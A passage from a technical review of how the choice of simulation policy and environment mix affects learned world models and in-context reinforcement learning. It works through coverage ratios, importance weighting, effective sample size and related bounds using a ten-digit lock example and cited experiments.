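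Suwandi uses this to derive a bound that does not need a finite ratio. Choose a cutoff c of at least 1, and call a history-action pair poorly covered if its ratio exceeds c. Let δ(c) be the probability that an episode under the deployment policy meets at least one poorly covered pair. Then

value error ≤ δ(c) + √((ln 2 / 2) × c × η).

The proof uses a hybrid environment that behaves like the mixture until the episode reaches a poorly covered pair, and like the learned approximation from then on. The hybrid and the mixture differ only in episodes that reach such a pair, so the total variation distance between them is at most δ(c). The hybrid and the learned approximation differ only at pairs with a ratio of c or less. Applying the transfer argument to those pairs alone bounds the KL divergence by cη, and Pinsker's inequality then gives the square-root term. Adding the two distances gives the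 bound.

In the modified lock, the ratio rises to about 11 over the first nine zeros and becomes infinite at the tenth. With a cutoff of c = 12, only the tenth zero is poorly covered, and δ is 0.02. If the training error budget is 0.00001 bits, the square root adds 0.006, and the total is about 0.026. The engineer can choose the cutoff that gives the smallest total. A cutoff of 1 would be a bad choice here because even the first zero has a ratio slightly above 1, which would raise δ to 0.51.

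Both terms are necessary. If the model is perfect on everything in the simulated data, η is zero and so is the square root. The value error would still be 0.02 if the lock always gave a reward after ten zeros and the model predicted that it never would. The square root is needed too. With the original lock, random presses and c = 1,024, no pair is poorly covered, so δ is zero, but the value error is 0.5.

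Prediction error has to be counted at every step, because a forecaster in an unfamiliar branch can be wrong again at each later one. Suwandi bounds the total squared error of the forecasts by (ln 2)cη plus twice the excess occupancy, which is the amount by which deployment occupancy exceeds c times training occupancy, summed over all steps. If the modified lock ran for another 50 steps after the tenth zero, this excess would grow from 0.02 to 1.02. The value bound would still add only 0.02, because it counts each episode once.

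How δ(c) varies with c is more informative than the maximum ratio or an average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for language models in *The Coverage Principle*. They study the probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the trained model. Whether drawing N responses and keeping the best one works depends on this probability. In their graph-reasoning experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while this tail probability did not. They point out that neither quantity can be estimated in general, because the data distribution's probabilities are unknown. An engineer who knows both policies, however, can estimate δ(c) by running the deployment policy, multiplying the action-probability ratios along each episode, and counting the episodes in which the product ever exceeds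 c.

### Measuring the damage in a simulator

If a simulator reproduces the deployment environments in the right proportions, the engineer can skip the bounds, run the deployment policy and measure the log loss on the resulting histories. In the original lock, the model's expected loss is 1.0006 bits per episode under random presses and 1.60 bits under the deployment policy. Over a hundred deployment episodes, the engineer would also see the lock give a reward about 25% of the time, give or take 4 percentage points, while the model predicts 75%. A hundred episodes of random presses would probably not include the string.

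The two losses differ by 0.60 bits, but the excess loss rose by 0.79. The lowest achievable loss fell from nearly 1 bit to 0.81 because the payout after ten zeros is easier to predict than a fair coin. Conversely, a deployment policy that visits noisier histories raises the log loss even if the model is perfect. In a small simulator, the engineer can remove this effect by subtracting the exact mixture's loss on the same histories. Suwandi notes that with finitely many environments, rational probabilities and a fixed horizon, a program can calculate the occupancies and policy values exactly.

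Researchers have begun to run this comparison on world models, which are learned models of an environment's dynamics. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) evaluates its models on trajectories from a random policy, chosen because it covers many states. Since each model's own controller visits a narrower region, the paper then repeats its main analyses on trajectories from those controllers. Each model gets a different test set in these repeated analyses, so the results compare each model only with itself and can't be used to rank the models. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares an active agent, which keeps collecting data with its own policy, with a passive agent that learns from the same data. The active agent's model had a consistently low loss on that agent's own trajectories. When the passive agent acted, its model's predictions kept diverging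 from what really happened, because the training data came from the active agent's behavior.

Prediction loss does not measure task success. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) ran 256 trajectories in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings on Push-T, a block-pushing task. Prediction error rose with unfamiliarity, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This is consistent with the value bound, which limits the value error when the excess log loss is small but does not constrain individual plans when it is large. The experiment also averaged squared error over each whole trajectory, which can obscure one decisive mistake among many accurate predictions. An engineer who can run the deployment policy should therefore record returns as well as loss.

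### Measuring the damage from logs

When the deployment policy cannot be run and the only data are episodes from the simulation policy, importance weighting corrects for the difference in how often the two policies produce each episode. It weights each logged episode by its importance ratio w, the product of the action-probability ratios over all its steps. Averaging w times a quantity, such as the return or the model's log loss, over the logs gives, in expectation, that quantity's average under the deployment policy. Weighting the loss at a given step requires only the ratios up to that step's action. As Jiang and Xie note, the estimate is unbiased if the simulation policy gives a positive probability to every action that the deployment policy might take.

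An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Among 10,000 random episodes of the lock, about ten contain the string of zeros. These have a weight of 1,024 each, and all the others have a weight of zero. The estimated value of the deployment policy is 0.25 on average, with a standard error of 0.16. It would take about 137,000 logged episodes to match the accuracy of 100 episodes run with the deployment policy. If the deployment policy can be up to C times as likely as the simulation policy to take an action, the weights can reach C to the power of the number of steps, a problem Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon.

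The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is meant to be the number of episodes from the deployment policy that would give an equally accurate estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes its range: it equals the number of logged episodes if all weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. In the lock it is simply the number of logged episodes that contain the string. For large samples it is the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates that average to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, which is the average squared weight minus one.

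Deployment policies that press 0 often, but not always, show how these quantities compare when the logs contain random presses.

| Chance of pressing 0 at each step | Coverage ratio | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 episodes | KL divergence between the policies' episodes, in bits | 2 to the power of that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.2 | 1.5 | 6,756 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
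| 90% | 357 | 141 | 71 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 10 | 1,024 |

The last column matters because of a result in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015). The number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the sampling distribution, or 2 to the power of the divergence if it is in bits. Estimates fail with fewer samples and succeed with more, up to a margin that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight fluctuates. With only ten presses the margin is wide. In the 90% row the logarithm has a standard deviation of 3 bits, so the figure of 40 could be off by a factor of eight in either direction. One of the paper's examples also compares coins of different bias, and it shows that a calculation based on the variance can greatly overstate the number of samples needed. *Freshness-Aware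 Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the matching inequality, that the effective sample size is at most the number of samples divided by the exponential of the divergence.

The average squared weight can also tighten the bound on value error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. Such a model usually learns from responses by earlier policies and then scores those of a new one. The paper shows that the model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most the square root of the product of the average squared weight and the model's mean squared error in training. For the lock policy that presses 0 with a 90% chance, this gives a value error of at most 0.185, compared with 0.31 from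 the coverage ratio. The actual error is 0.174. For reward models, the bound requires the mean squared error relative to the true reward, which preference comparisons usually don't reveal.

### When the weights mislead

The effective sample size uses only logged episodes, so it can miss a branch that the logs lack. In the modified lock, where the simulation policy never completes the ten zeros, every logged episode has a weight of 0.98. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100%, even though 2% of the deployment policy's episodes enter a branch with no data.

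The average weight gives a partial check, because its expected value is 1 when the logs can cover everything. Here the average is 0.98. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same average to prove that samples below the required size fail, because their average weight is likely to be well below 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilize the estimate, removes this warning sign. *Advantage Matching* (2026), which trains language models to reason, reports average trajectory weights that differ from 1 and attributes this to a mismatch between the learned policy and the one that generated the text. A mismatch alone would not change the expected average, but missing coverage, too few samples, or recorded probabilities that differ from those the sampler used could each move the observed average away from 1.

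The estimated variance is no more reliable. With 1,000 random episodes of the original lock, there is a 38% chance that none contains the string. In that case, the estimated value of the deployment policy and its estimated variance are both zero, so the estimate looks completely certain. For this kind of reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance estimated from the sample to decide when there is enough data.

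Engineers often calculate weights for single actions instead of whole episodes. The learning algorithm in *P3O* (Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola, 2019) does this, and uses the effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, to set how much it relies on old data. This fraction measures how much the two policies disagree in the situations that the logs contain, but not how rarely the logs contain the situations that matter. For the original lock, the single-action fraction is 50% and the whole-episode fraction is about 0.1%.

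Even the single-action fraction can fall suddenly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks it for each token, or word fragment, while a small language model trains on text from a slightly outdated copy of itself. The fraction fell below one half at step 11, when the average natural log ratio was only −0.15. A few tokens accounted for most of the drift; if the log ratios had followed a bell curve, the same average would have implied a fraction of 74%. In a larger model, importance weighting stopped containing the mismatch at the same step that the fraction crossed one half, and by step 30 the deviation was 152 times its floor.

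Whole-episode weights are even more fragile because small differences multiply. A 1% difference on each of 1,000 tokens, all in the same direction, gives a weight of about 21,000. Practical systems therefore often cap the weights. *Stable Asynchrony* notes that this reduces the variance but adds bias. With a cap of 100, the expected estimate for the lock falls from 0.25 to 0.024.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, retrace the derivation of the usual formula for effective sample size and conclude that it relies on so many assumptions that the formula is hard to regard as even a reasonable approximation. The formula also contains only the weights, so it gives the same answer for every quantity an engineer might estimate, including those that depend mostly on rare episodes. A high effective sample size is therefore not enough to trust an estimate from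 logs, though a low one is still a good reason to distrust it.

### The ratio in offline reinforcement learning

The coverage ratio is closely related to the *concentrability coefficient* in *offline reinforcement learning*, the study of learning policies from fixed data. Jiang and Xie trace this coefficient to work published in 2007, 2010 and 2019. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a state and an action, of the pair's frequency under the target policy to its frequency in the data. A state is a summary of the situation that is sufficient to predict what follows.

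Their bounds have the same form as the value bound for histories. One method they analyse picks a value function from a finite set of candidates by minimising the Bellman error, which is the gap between a predicted value and the sum of the next reward and the discounted value predicted afterwards. Its error in a policy's value is at most proportional to √(C log N / n), where C is the coefficient, N is the number of candidates and n is the number of data points. The ratio log N / n plays the role of the training error budget. A coefficient of 1,024 therefore requires about 1,024 times as much data as a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee.

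The ratio can be much smaller when it is computed on states instead of histories. Jiang and Xie describe a process with one state and two actions. If the data come from random actions, each action appears half the time, so the ratio for a policy that always takes the same action is 2 at any horizon. On full histories of ten steps, it is 1,024. The smaller ratio is the right one for a method that uses the fact that there is only one state. A network that takes the whole history as input can make different errors after different histories, even if they all lead to the same state. Suwandi cautions that compressing the context does not by itself justify measuring coverage on the compressed states. Other versions of the coefficient measure coverage on features of states, which helps only under further assumptions about the learner.

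The state-based coefficient is smaller but harder to calculate. For full histories, the environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the two policies' action probabilities. They don't generally cancel for states, because different histories can lead to the same state. How often each state occurs then depends on the environment's dynamics, which are usually unknown. When the target is the best possible policy, that policy is also unknown. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats effective sample sizes and estimated density ratios as approximate substitutes for the coefficient.

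A guarantee can require a bounded coefficient for one policy or for all of them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that covering only the optimal policy is a much weaker requirement than covering every policy, which takes highly exploratory data. The lock shows how strong the requirement to cover every policy is, because it has 1,024 strings and a deterministic policy for each. Under any simulation policy, at least one string has a probability of 1/1,024 or less, so the policy for that string has a coverage ratio of at least 1,024.

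## Choosing a fixed simulation policy

No simulation policy can cover every string of the ten-digit lock well, so an engineer has to decide which deployment policies the data should cover. In the simplest designs, the engineer decides this before training starts and keeps the same simulation policy throughout.

### Random actions, a good policy, and a good policy with noise

Uniformly random actions suit an engineer who knows nothing about the deployment policy. With A actions and H steps, every action sequence has probability 1/A^H, so no deployment policy has a ratio above A^H. For the lock, no other simulation policy has a lower worst-case ratio. Random actions also need no trained policy. But A^H grows exponentially with the number of steps. A navigation task with five actions and 49 steps, which is small by current standards, has about 10³⁴ action sequences. As with the lock, the training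 loss can be low even if the model makes errors on sequences that random actions almost never produce.

If the engineer simulates with one good policy and deploys it unchanged, the ratio is 1, but it is infinite if the deployed policy ever takes an action that the good policy never takes. In a one-step example from Suwandi, the simulation policy always takes a safe action that yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. An untried action yields the same reward with probability 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1, so a planner that uses the model stays with the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward. The error appears in neither the training loss nor the deployed system's own record, as with the bandit trained only on left pulls.

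A common compromise is to add random deviations to the good policy at every step. If the simulation policy takes the deployed action with probability p at each step, the ratio after H steps is (1/p)^H. With two actions, replacing 10% of choices with random ones gives p = 0.95, so the ratio is 1.7 after 10 steps, 169 after 100, and more than 28,000 after 200. A noise level that caused no problems in short test episodes can therefore ruin coverage in long ones.

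Lowering the noise as the horizon grows avoids this. If the simulation policy deviates once per episode on average, the ratio for the good policy stays near 2.7 however long the episode is. However, repeated deviations are then poorly covered. Over 100 steps, a deployment policy that deviates from the good policy at two particular steps has a ratio of about 27,000.

### Mixing by the step or by the episode

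Suppose the engineer combines two policies for the lock, "always 0" and "always 1", in equal parts. If the simulator flips a coin before each press to decide which policy acts, the presses are uniformly random, and the ratio for a deployment policy that always presses 0 is 1,024. If the simulator flips the coin once and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode, half of all episodes consist of ten zeros, and the ratio is 2.

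The faulty model's wrong forecast after ten zeros adds 0.79 bits to the loss whenever it occurs. With a coin flip per episode, it occurs half the time, so the model's training loss is 1.30 bits per episode, compared with a minimum of 0.91. With a coin flip per press, the model's loss is 1.0006 bits, compared with a minimum of 0.9998.

The new data don't change this model's deployment error, which is 0.79 bits whether computed as 2 × 0.4 or 1,024 × 0.00077. But they give an optimiser a strong signal to correct the mistake, and an engineer who compares forecasts with outcomes will notice it within a few dozen episodes.

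A mixture drawn once per episode still counts as a single policy, because the history shows which component is likely to be acting. In the lock, the mixture presses 0 with probability one half at the start, and after a first 0 it continues with 0 for certain. Suwandi gives the general formula. With gⱼ for the share of episodes that follow policy πⱼ, and Qⱼ(h) for the product of the probabilities that πⱼ gives to the actions in h,

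β(a | h) = Σⱼ gⱼ Qⱼ(h) πⱼ(a | h) / Σⱼ gⱼ Qⱼ(h).

The earlier results for a single simulation policy therefore apply to the mixture, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the environment. Pooling logs from different casinos violates that condition.

Suwandi also proves a general limit on the ratio. Let π be a policy that the simulator follows in a share g of episodes. The occupancy of any history h and action a under the mixture is the average of its occupancies under the components, weighted by their shares. All the terms are nonnegative, so dropping every component except π leaves

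d_β(h, a) ≥ g d_π(h, a).

The ratio d_π/d_β is at most 1/g. The horizon, the number of actions and the environment don't appear in this bound.

If even 10% of episodes follow the deployment policy, its ratio is at most 10, whereas with none it can be infinite. The bound on value error scales with the square root of the ratio, so it is at most 3.2 times what it would be if all the episodes followed that policy and the training error budget were the same. An engineer with k candidate policies can give each an equal share of the episodes, which keeps every candidate's ratio to at most k. If the candidates end up on entirely different histories, no other simulation policy does better for the worst-covered candidate, because the candidates' shares of the data can't sum to more than one.

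The rule covers the policies in the mixture but not policies that combine parts of them. With a mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", a deployment policy that presses five zeros and then five ones has an infinite ratio. Random episodes can fill such gaps. If half of the episodes follow "always 0" and half use random presses, the ratio is 2 for "always 0" and at most 2,048 for every other policy. Compared with purely random data, this doubles the worst-case ratio but cuts the ratio for the likely policy by a factor of 512.

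A lower ratio doesn't guarantee a better model, as Suwandi points out, because changing the data can also change the training error a network can reach. If an engineer adds a dozen policies to the mixture, the network may fit each policy less well. The product of the ratio and the budget is therefore the quantity to compare.

### Starting from chosen situations

Mistakes late in a long episode are hard to train away, because few simulated episodes get that far along the deployed path. The simulator can instead follow that path for a random number of steps before it explores. In the lock example, it would draw a number from 0 to 9, press that many zeros, and then press at random. The ratio is then 10 both for "always 0" and for a policy that presses nine zeros and then a 1. The second policy's ratio is 2,048 when half of the simulated episodes are all zeros and half are random. A planner that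 improves a good policy by changing its last few steps produces histories like the second policy's.

Many simulators can restore a saved situation directly, without replaying the steps that led to it. This is safe when the situation determines everything that matters for what comes next, as a board position nearly does in Go. It can corrupt the training data when the environment has hidden properties. Suppose an engineer starts episodes of the two-armed bandit from a history with two paid pulls of the right lever, then draws a fresh machine that is rich or poor with equal probability. The right lever will pay on half of the next pulls, although the correct forecast after that history is 89%. To start from this history correctly, the engineer has to draw the machine from its probability given the history, so that it is rich about 99% of the time. Replaying the actions and keeping the resulting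 observations also avoids the problem.

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a leading professional player in 2016, used a value network to estimate from a board position which side would win. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program generated the network's training positions. For each game, the program drew a number U between 1 and 450. A network that imitated human players chose the first U − 1 moves, the program played one legal move at random, and a stronger network, improved by reinforcement learning, then played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set, together with the result of the game.

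The human-like moves give realistic positions, and the random move adds positions that neither network's play would reach but that a search through possible moves may need to evaluate. The strong network has to play the rest because the value network is meant to predict the result of strong play. The random move comes before the recorded position, so it changes only how often each position occurs, whereas random moves after that position would have changed the correct prediction.

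Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained the network on every position from human games. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, and the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then took one position from each of 30 million self-play games, and the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The human data contained 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, so the two sets had about the same number of positions, but the self-play set had almost 190 times as many independent results. The players also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking one position per game. This rule doesn't change coverage, but it lowers the error that the network can reach on unseen data from the same source.

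The lock can also be used to examine coverage when only one action per episode is random. If the simulator picks one press at random, chooses that digit by a coin flip, and presses 0 everywhere else, the ratio for "always 0" is 2 at any horizon. For a policy that presses 1 at one particular press and 0 otherwise, the ratio is 20. With 100 presses, the two ratios are 2 and 200, compared with 169 and about 3,200 for noise at every step with p = 0.95.

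The table compares the designs on the ten-digit lock, with the slip at the worst-covered press. The last column gives the highest ratio across all deployment policies.

| Simulation policy | "Always 0" | One slip | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| "Always 0" | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 0 with probability 0.95 at each press | 1.7 | 32 | about 10¹³ |
| Half of episodes "always 0", half random | 2 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
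| Zeros up to a random point, then random presses | 10 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Zeros with one random press | 2 | 20 | infinite |

### An average ratio for learned decision-makers

Most experiments on these choices come from *in-context reinforcement learning*, which trains a network to learn a new task from the history it reads, without changing its weights. For this setting, Lin and colleagues replace the maximum ratio with an average. Their *distribution ratio* R is the product of the action-probability ratios over a whole episode, averaged over episodes in which the expert acts. The expert is the ideal target that the network imitates, such as Thompson sampling when the labels are optimal actions. R equals the average squared importance weight over simulated episodes, so it is never larger than the maximum ratio.

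They prove that the gap in total reward between the trained network and this target is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

c T² √R × (√(log(N T / δ) / n) + √ε).

T is the number of steps, n is the number of training episodes and c is a constant. N measures how many meaningfully different networks the architecture can represent, and ε measures how badly the best of them fits the target. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The proof rewrites the network's average error on the expert's histories as a weighted average over simulated histories. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds this average by the product of two factors. One is √R, the root of the average squared weight, and the other is the imitation error on the training distribution, which ordinary statistical theory controls. If R rises from 1 to 10 and ε is negligible, the same guarantee requires about ten times as many episodes.

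R is 1 when the same algorithm generates the histories and supplies the labels. In the worst case, R grows exponentially with T or is infinite. Lin and colleagues suggest adding episodes generated by the expert or by a similar algorithm. If these make up a share α of all episodes, they give R as order 1/α. This is an instance of the 1/g rule, since an average ratio can't exceed the maximum ratio.

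The researchers tested the idea on bandits with five arms and 200 pulls. They drew each arm's reward probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and always used the best arm as the label. A share α of the histories came from Thompson sampling and the rest from uniformly random pulls, with α set to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. For each α, they trained a small transformer on 100,000 histories and ran it 500 times. Performance worsened as the distribution ratio rose, as the theory predicts.

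The network trained only on random pulls nevertheless performed about as well as Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls. There are 5³⁰, or roughly 10²¹, possible sequences of 30 pulls, so a bound based on full histories would have allowed failure much earlier. The network probably did well because the best choice depends only on how often each arm was pulled and how often it gave a reward, and the network had learned to treat many different histories alike. Thompson sampling later concentrates on one arm, while random data contain about 40 pulls of each. Even the pull counts in a history with 150 pulls of the same arm are then unlike those in the training data.

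Whether the simulator chooses between Thompson sampling and random pulls once per episode or before every pull matters as much here as in the lock. If it chose before every pull, with α = 0.1, an action that Thompson sampling was certain to take would have probability 0.28 under the simulator. Over 200 such pulls, the maximum ratio would exceed 10¹¹⁰. If the simulator chooses once per episode, the ratio is at most 10.

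### Training on random histories

By 2023, in-context reinforcement learning had two standard methods, both with demanding data requirements. Algorithm distillation needed records of agents improving at their tasks, which meant training a separate agent for each of a thousand or more tasks. The decision-pretrained transformer could learn from histories generated by random actions, but it needed the optimal action as a label in every training task. Later work relaxed both requirements for particular kinds of task.

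*Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) used random actions for both the histories and the labels. To label a situation, the method tries each available action once, follows it with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and chooses the action whose trial had the highest return. In bandits, it pulls every arm many times and uses the arm with the best average as the label.

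One of their tasks is Darkroom, a 7 × 7 grid with a hidden goal, five actions and 49 steps. They trained on 39 goals and tested on the other 10. Each recorded transition starts from a randomly chosen cell, so the history is a set of separate steps rather than a continuous path. The 245 combinations of cell and action are equally frequent in the data, so the ratio on these combinations is at most 245 for any policy and any horizon, compared with about 10³⁴ on full action sequences. The smaller figure is relevant only if the network exploits the structure of the grid, and the results suggest that it did.

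The method earned 149% more reward in Darkroom than the best competing method when both used histories from random actions, and 42% more when they collected their own histories. In Miniworld, a three-dimensional task with image inputs, the gains were 122% and 22%. These margins are partly due to Chen and Paternain also training the competing methods on random data, although those methods were designed for better data. A network trained on the same random histories but with optimal labels is a more informative comparison. Averaged over five tasks, the new method came within 18.6% of that network's performance with random histories and 12.3% with its own. In Miniworld it reached only about half of that network's performance. Random histories were thus good enough for the small tasks, where random labels reduced performance only slightly.

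The labels are correct only if the action that is best when followed by random play is also best when followed by optimal play. Chen and Paternain prove that this condition holds for a simple corridor with one rewarded goal and acknowledge that it can fail with two rewards. It also fails in a modified lock where ten zeros pay one coin, any string that begins with 1 pays 0.01 coins, and everything else pays nothing. After a first 0, random presses complete the string of zeros once in 512 attempts on average, which is worth about 0.002 coins. The method would therefore label 1 as the better first press, although pressing 0 throughout pays a hundred times as much.

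The number of random steps after each trial action also matters, and in Darkroom seven worked best. The method discards any situation from which no trial reaches the goal in time, so with fewer steps the network trains only on cells close to the goal. With more steps, random wandering produces more wrong labels. The filtering also keeps the goal near the cell that the network must label in training, so that cell carries information about where the goal is. In deployment the goal may be on the far side of the room, a case that training did not include.

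### Training on noisy and suboptimal histories

Random actions rarely produce the purposeful behaviour that some tasks need. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, started with a demonstrator that could already do the task and mixed in random actions so that its records resembled a learner's. Every action is random at the start of a record, and the probability of a random action falls slightly after each step until the demonstrator chooses all or nearly all of the actions. As in algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to predict the next action across many episodes of the same task. The noise schedule replaces the thousand trained learners, but each training task still requires a demonstrator.

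In the main test, the noise never fell to zero, so the best policy in the data was only 40% or 50% as good as the optimum. The trained networks did considerably better than that policy on new tasks.

| Task | Best policy in the data | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door, where the agent must find a hidden key and then a door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
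| Watermaze, a three-dimensional search from images | 0.52 | 0.92 |

This worked only while the data contained enough successes. In Key-to-Door, networks trained on demonstrators that earned 30% of the maximum reward still outperformed them, but had trouble finding the door. At 15%, the networks learned only to collect the key. Zisman and colleagues suggest that the records contained too few visits to the door. The loss on those records would not reveal such a gap in coverage.

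The speed of the schedule also mattered. With the total amount of data fixed, results in Key-to-Door were best when the noise took 2,000 episodes to fade, and worse at 200, 4,000 and 10,000. Zisman and colleagues attribute the worse results of the faster schedule to a lack of exploration, and those of the slower schedules to improvement too gradual for the network to detect in the stretch of history it can read.

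Another cause may contribute with the fastest schedules. In the two grid tasks, the demonstrators know where the hidden objects are, which breaks the common-policy condition, and their actions reveal information that the deployed network won't have. Long periods of random movement reduce this problem, because a reward has often revealed the goal before the demonstrator starts to head straight for it. With a fast schedule, more of the purposeful steps come before that reward.

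Companies often hold records from users of mixed ability and can't run a better demonstrator. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, keep such records as they are and change the weight of each action in training. Their method first trains a transformer to estimate an action's *advantage*, which is how much more reward follows it than follows the recorded policy's average choice in the same situation. It then multiplies the action's training loss by exp(advantage / η), where a smaller η favours good actions more strongly. In the ideal case, the trained policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

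recorded probability × exp(advantage / η).

Suppose a recorded policy takes the better of two actions 5% of the time, and that action is worth one unit more than the other. With η = 0.25, the formula raises the better action's probability to 74%. If the recorded policy never takes the better action, its probability stays at zero for every η, because the formula only reweights actions the policy already takes.

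Dong and colleagues report that their method matched Thompson sampling on bandits. On two navigation tasks and two continuous-control tasks, it performed in many cases about as well as a decision-pretrained transformer with optimal labels. An earlier version of Dong and colleagues' method was the strongest competing method in Chen and Paternain's experiments but performed much worse on purely random data. The two results are compatible, since random actions in a task with a distant goal include few good ones to reweight.

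These experiments show that in-context learning doesn't require records of real learners or optimal labels, but they don't show that every easily obtained simulation policy will work. Random histories succeeded on tasks that a small set of situations can describe, and weak demonstrators succeeded on tasks where they sometimes completed every stage.

### Which policy to use

An engineer who has a candidate deployment policy should usually start with a mixture that picks one policy at the start of each episode, because its bound doesn't worsen as the horizon grows. A reasonable mixture uses the candidate in a large share of episodes, the candidate with one or a few random actions in a smaller share, and random behaviour in the rest. In the table, H is the horizon, A is the number of actions, p is the chance of taking the deployed action at each step, and g is the share of episodes that follow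 the deployed policy.

| Simulation policy | Ratio for the deployed policy | Main cost | Sign of failure | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random actions | At most A^H | Enormous numbers of episodes at long horizons | Low training loss but poor forecasts once the system acts with a purpose | Episodes are short, or nothing is known about deployment |
| One good policy | 1 if deployed unchanged, otherwise often infinite | Obtaining the policy | None, because the system never tries the alternatives | The deployed system will run exactly this policy |
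| Good policy with random deviations at each step | (1/p)^H | Some worse episodes | Errors that grow with episode length | Deployment stays close to the good policy, and the noise can shrink as H grows |
| Mixture drawn once per episode | At most 1/g | Running every policy in the mixture | Large errors when the system switches between policies partway through | The engineer can list the likely deployment policies |
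| Chosen starting situations | About H if the starts are spread evenly along the deployed path and random actions follow with A = 2 | A simulator that can replay or restore situations | Good forecasts near the chosen starts and poor ones elsewhere | Late mistakes matter and full episodes rarely reach them |

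## Choosing which environments to simulate and how often

A network can be badly prepared for deployment even when the mixture of training policies covers every action that matters there, because the simulator also determines how often each environment occurs. If the simulator rarely produces an environment, histories from it make up little of the training data, whichever policy acts in it.

This can happen even without actions. Suppose a simulator produces episodes of 20 coin tosses, using a fair coin in 99% of episodes and a two-headed coin in the other 1%. After ten heads in a row, the probability that the coin has two heads is 91%, and the Bayesian mixture forecasts another head with a probability of 96%. A learned approximation might match the mixture except after 10 to 19 heads in a row, when it forecasts 50%. Its expected log loss is 20.0 bits per episode against a minimum of 19.9,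 so a training error budget of only 0.1 bits would allow it. In episodes with a two-headed coin, however, its last ten forecasts are all far too low.

### Rare environments

Li and Teng measure the total squared error of forecasts in a single environment. At each step, they take the difference between the forecast and the environment's probability for every possible observation, square these differences and add them up. They then sum over the steps and average over episodes. For the two-headed coin, the total is 2.9 for the mixture and 7.8 for the learned approximation. Most of the mixture's error comes from the first few tosses, when a fair coin is still the more likely explanation.

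They prove that in an environment of prior weight w, with a training error budget of η,

total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The logarithmic term comes from having to identify the environment, and it is present even for the exact mixture. The term η/w comes from imperfect training. An environment of weight w supplies a fraction w of the training episodes, so a history can be up to 1/w times as common in that environment as in the training data. This factor works like the coverage ratio, and it can turn an average error of η in training into an error of η/w in that environment.

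The coins illustrate the construction that Li and Teng use to show that the η/w term is unavoidable. The construction starts with an environment that always produces the same sequence, and a prefix of that sequence (here, ten heads) that the mixture produces with a small probability q. It replaces the next N forecasts along the sequence with 50% and leaves every other forecast alone. In training, the changes matter only in episodes that start with the prefix, where each change adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected loss rises by at most qN bits. If the expected loss may rise by η bits, about η/q forecasts can therefore be changed. In the chosen environment, every episode starts with the prefix and each changed forecast has a squared error of one half, so the total error is about η/(2q). If the prefix nearly identifies the environment, q is close to w, and the error matches the upper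 bound apart from a constant factor. For example, with a weight of one in 10,000, a long enough prefix and long enough episodes, a rise of 0.1 bits in expected loss allows nearly 1,000 wrong forecasts.

The same approximation adds little error on average. When Li and Teng average the squared error over environments, weighted by the prior, replacing the mixture with the learned approximation adds at most 0.69η. The mixture's forecast is a weighted mean of the environments' forecasts. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance to a point equals the average squared distance to their mean plus the squared distance from the mean to the point. The extra average error is therefore the squared distance between the approximation and the mixture, which the KL divergence limits. In the coin example, the extra average error is 0.05, because an extra error of about 5 occurs in 1% of episodes.

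Li and Teng suggest that this gap helps explain how models can do well on aggregate benchmarks and badly in rare environments. A simulator makes the gap easy to check, because the engineer knows which environment produced each episode and can calculate the loss separately for each kind of environment.

### When the prior changes

Deployment usually brings a different mix of environments, not a single one. Suppose that no environment is more than C times as frequent in deployment as in training. Li and Teng compare the learned approximation with the best possible forecaster for the deployment mix and prove that

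extra squared error ≤ 0.69 × (√log₂ C + √(Cη))².

If the prior stays the same, C is 1 and the bound reduces to the average case. If deployment contains only one environment, C is 1/w and the bound again grows like η/w.

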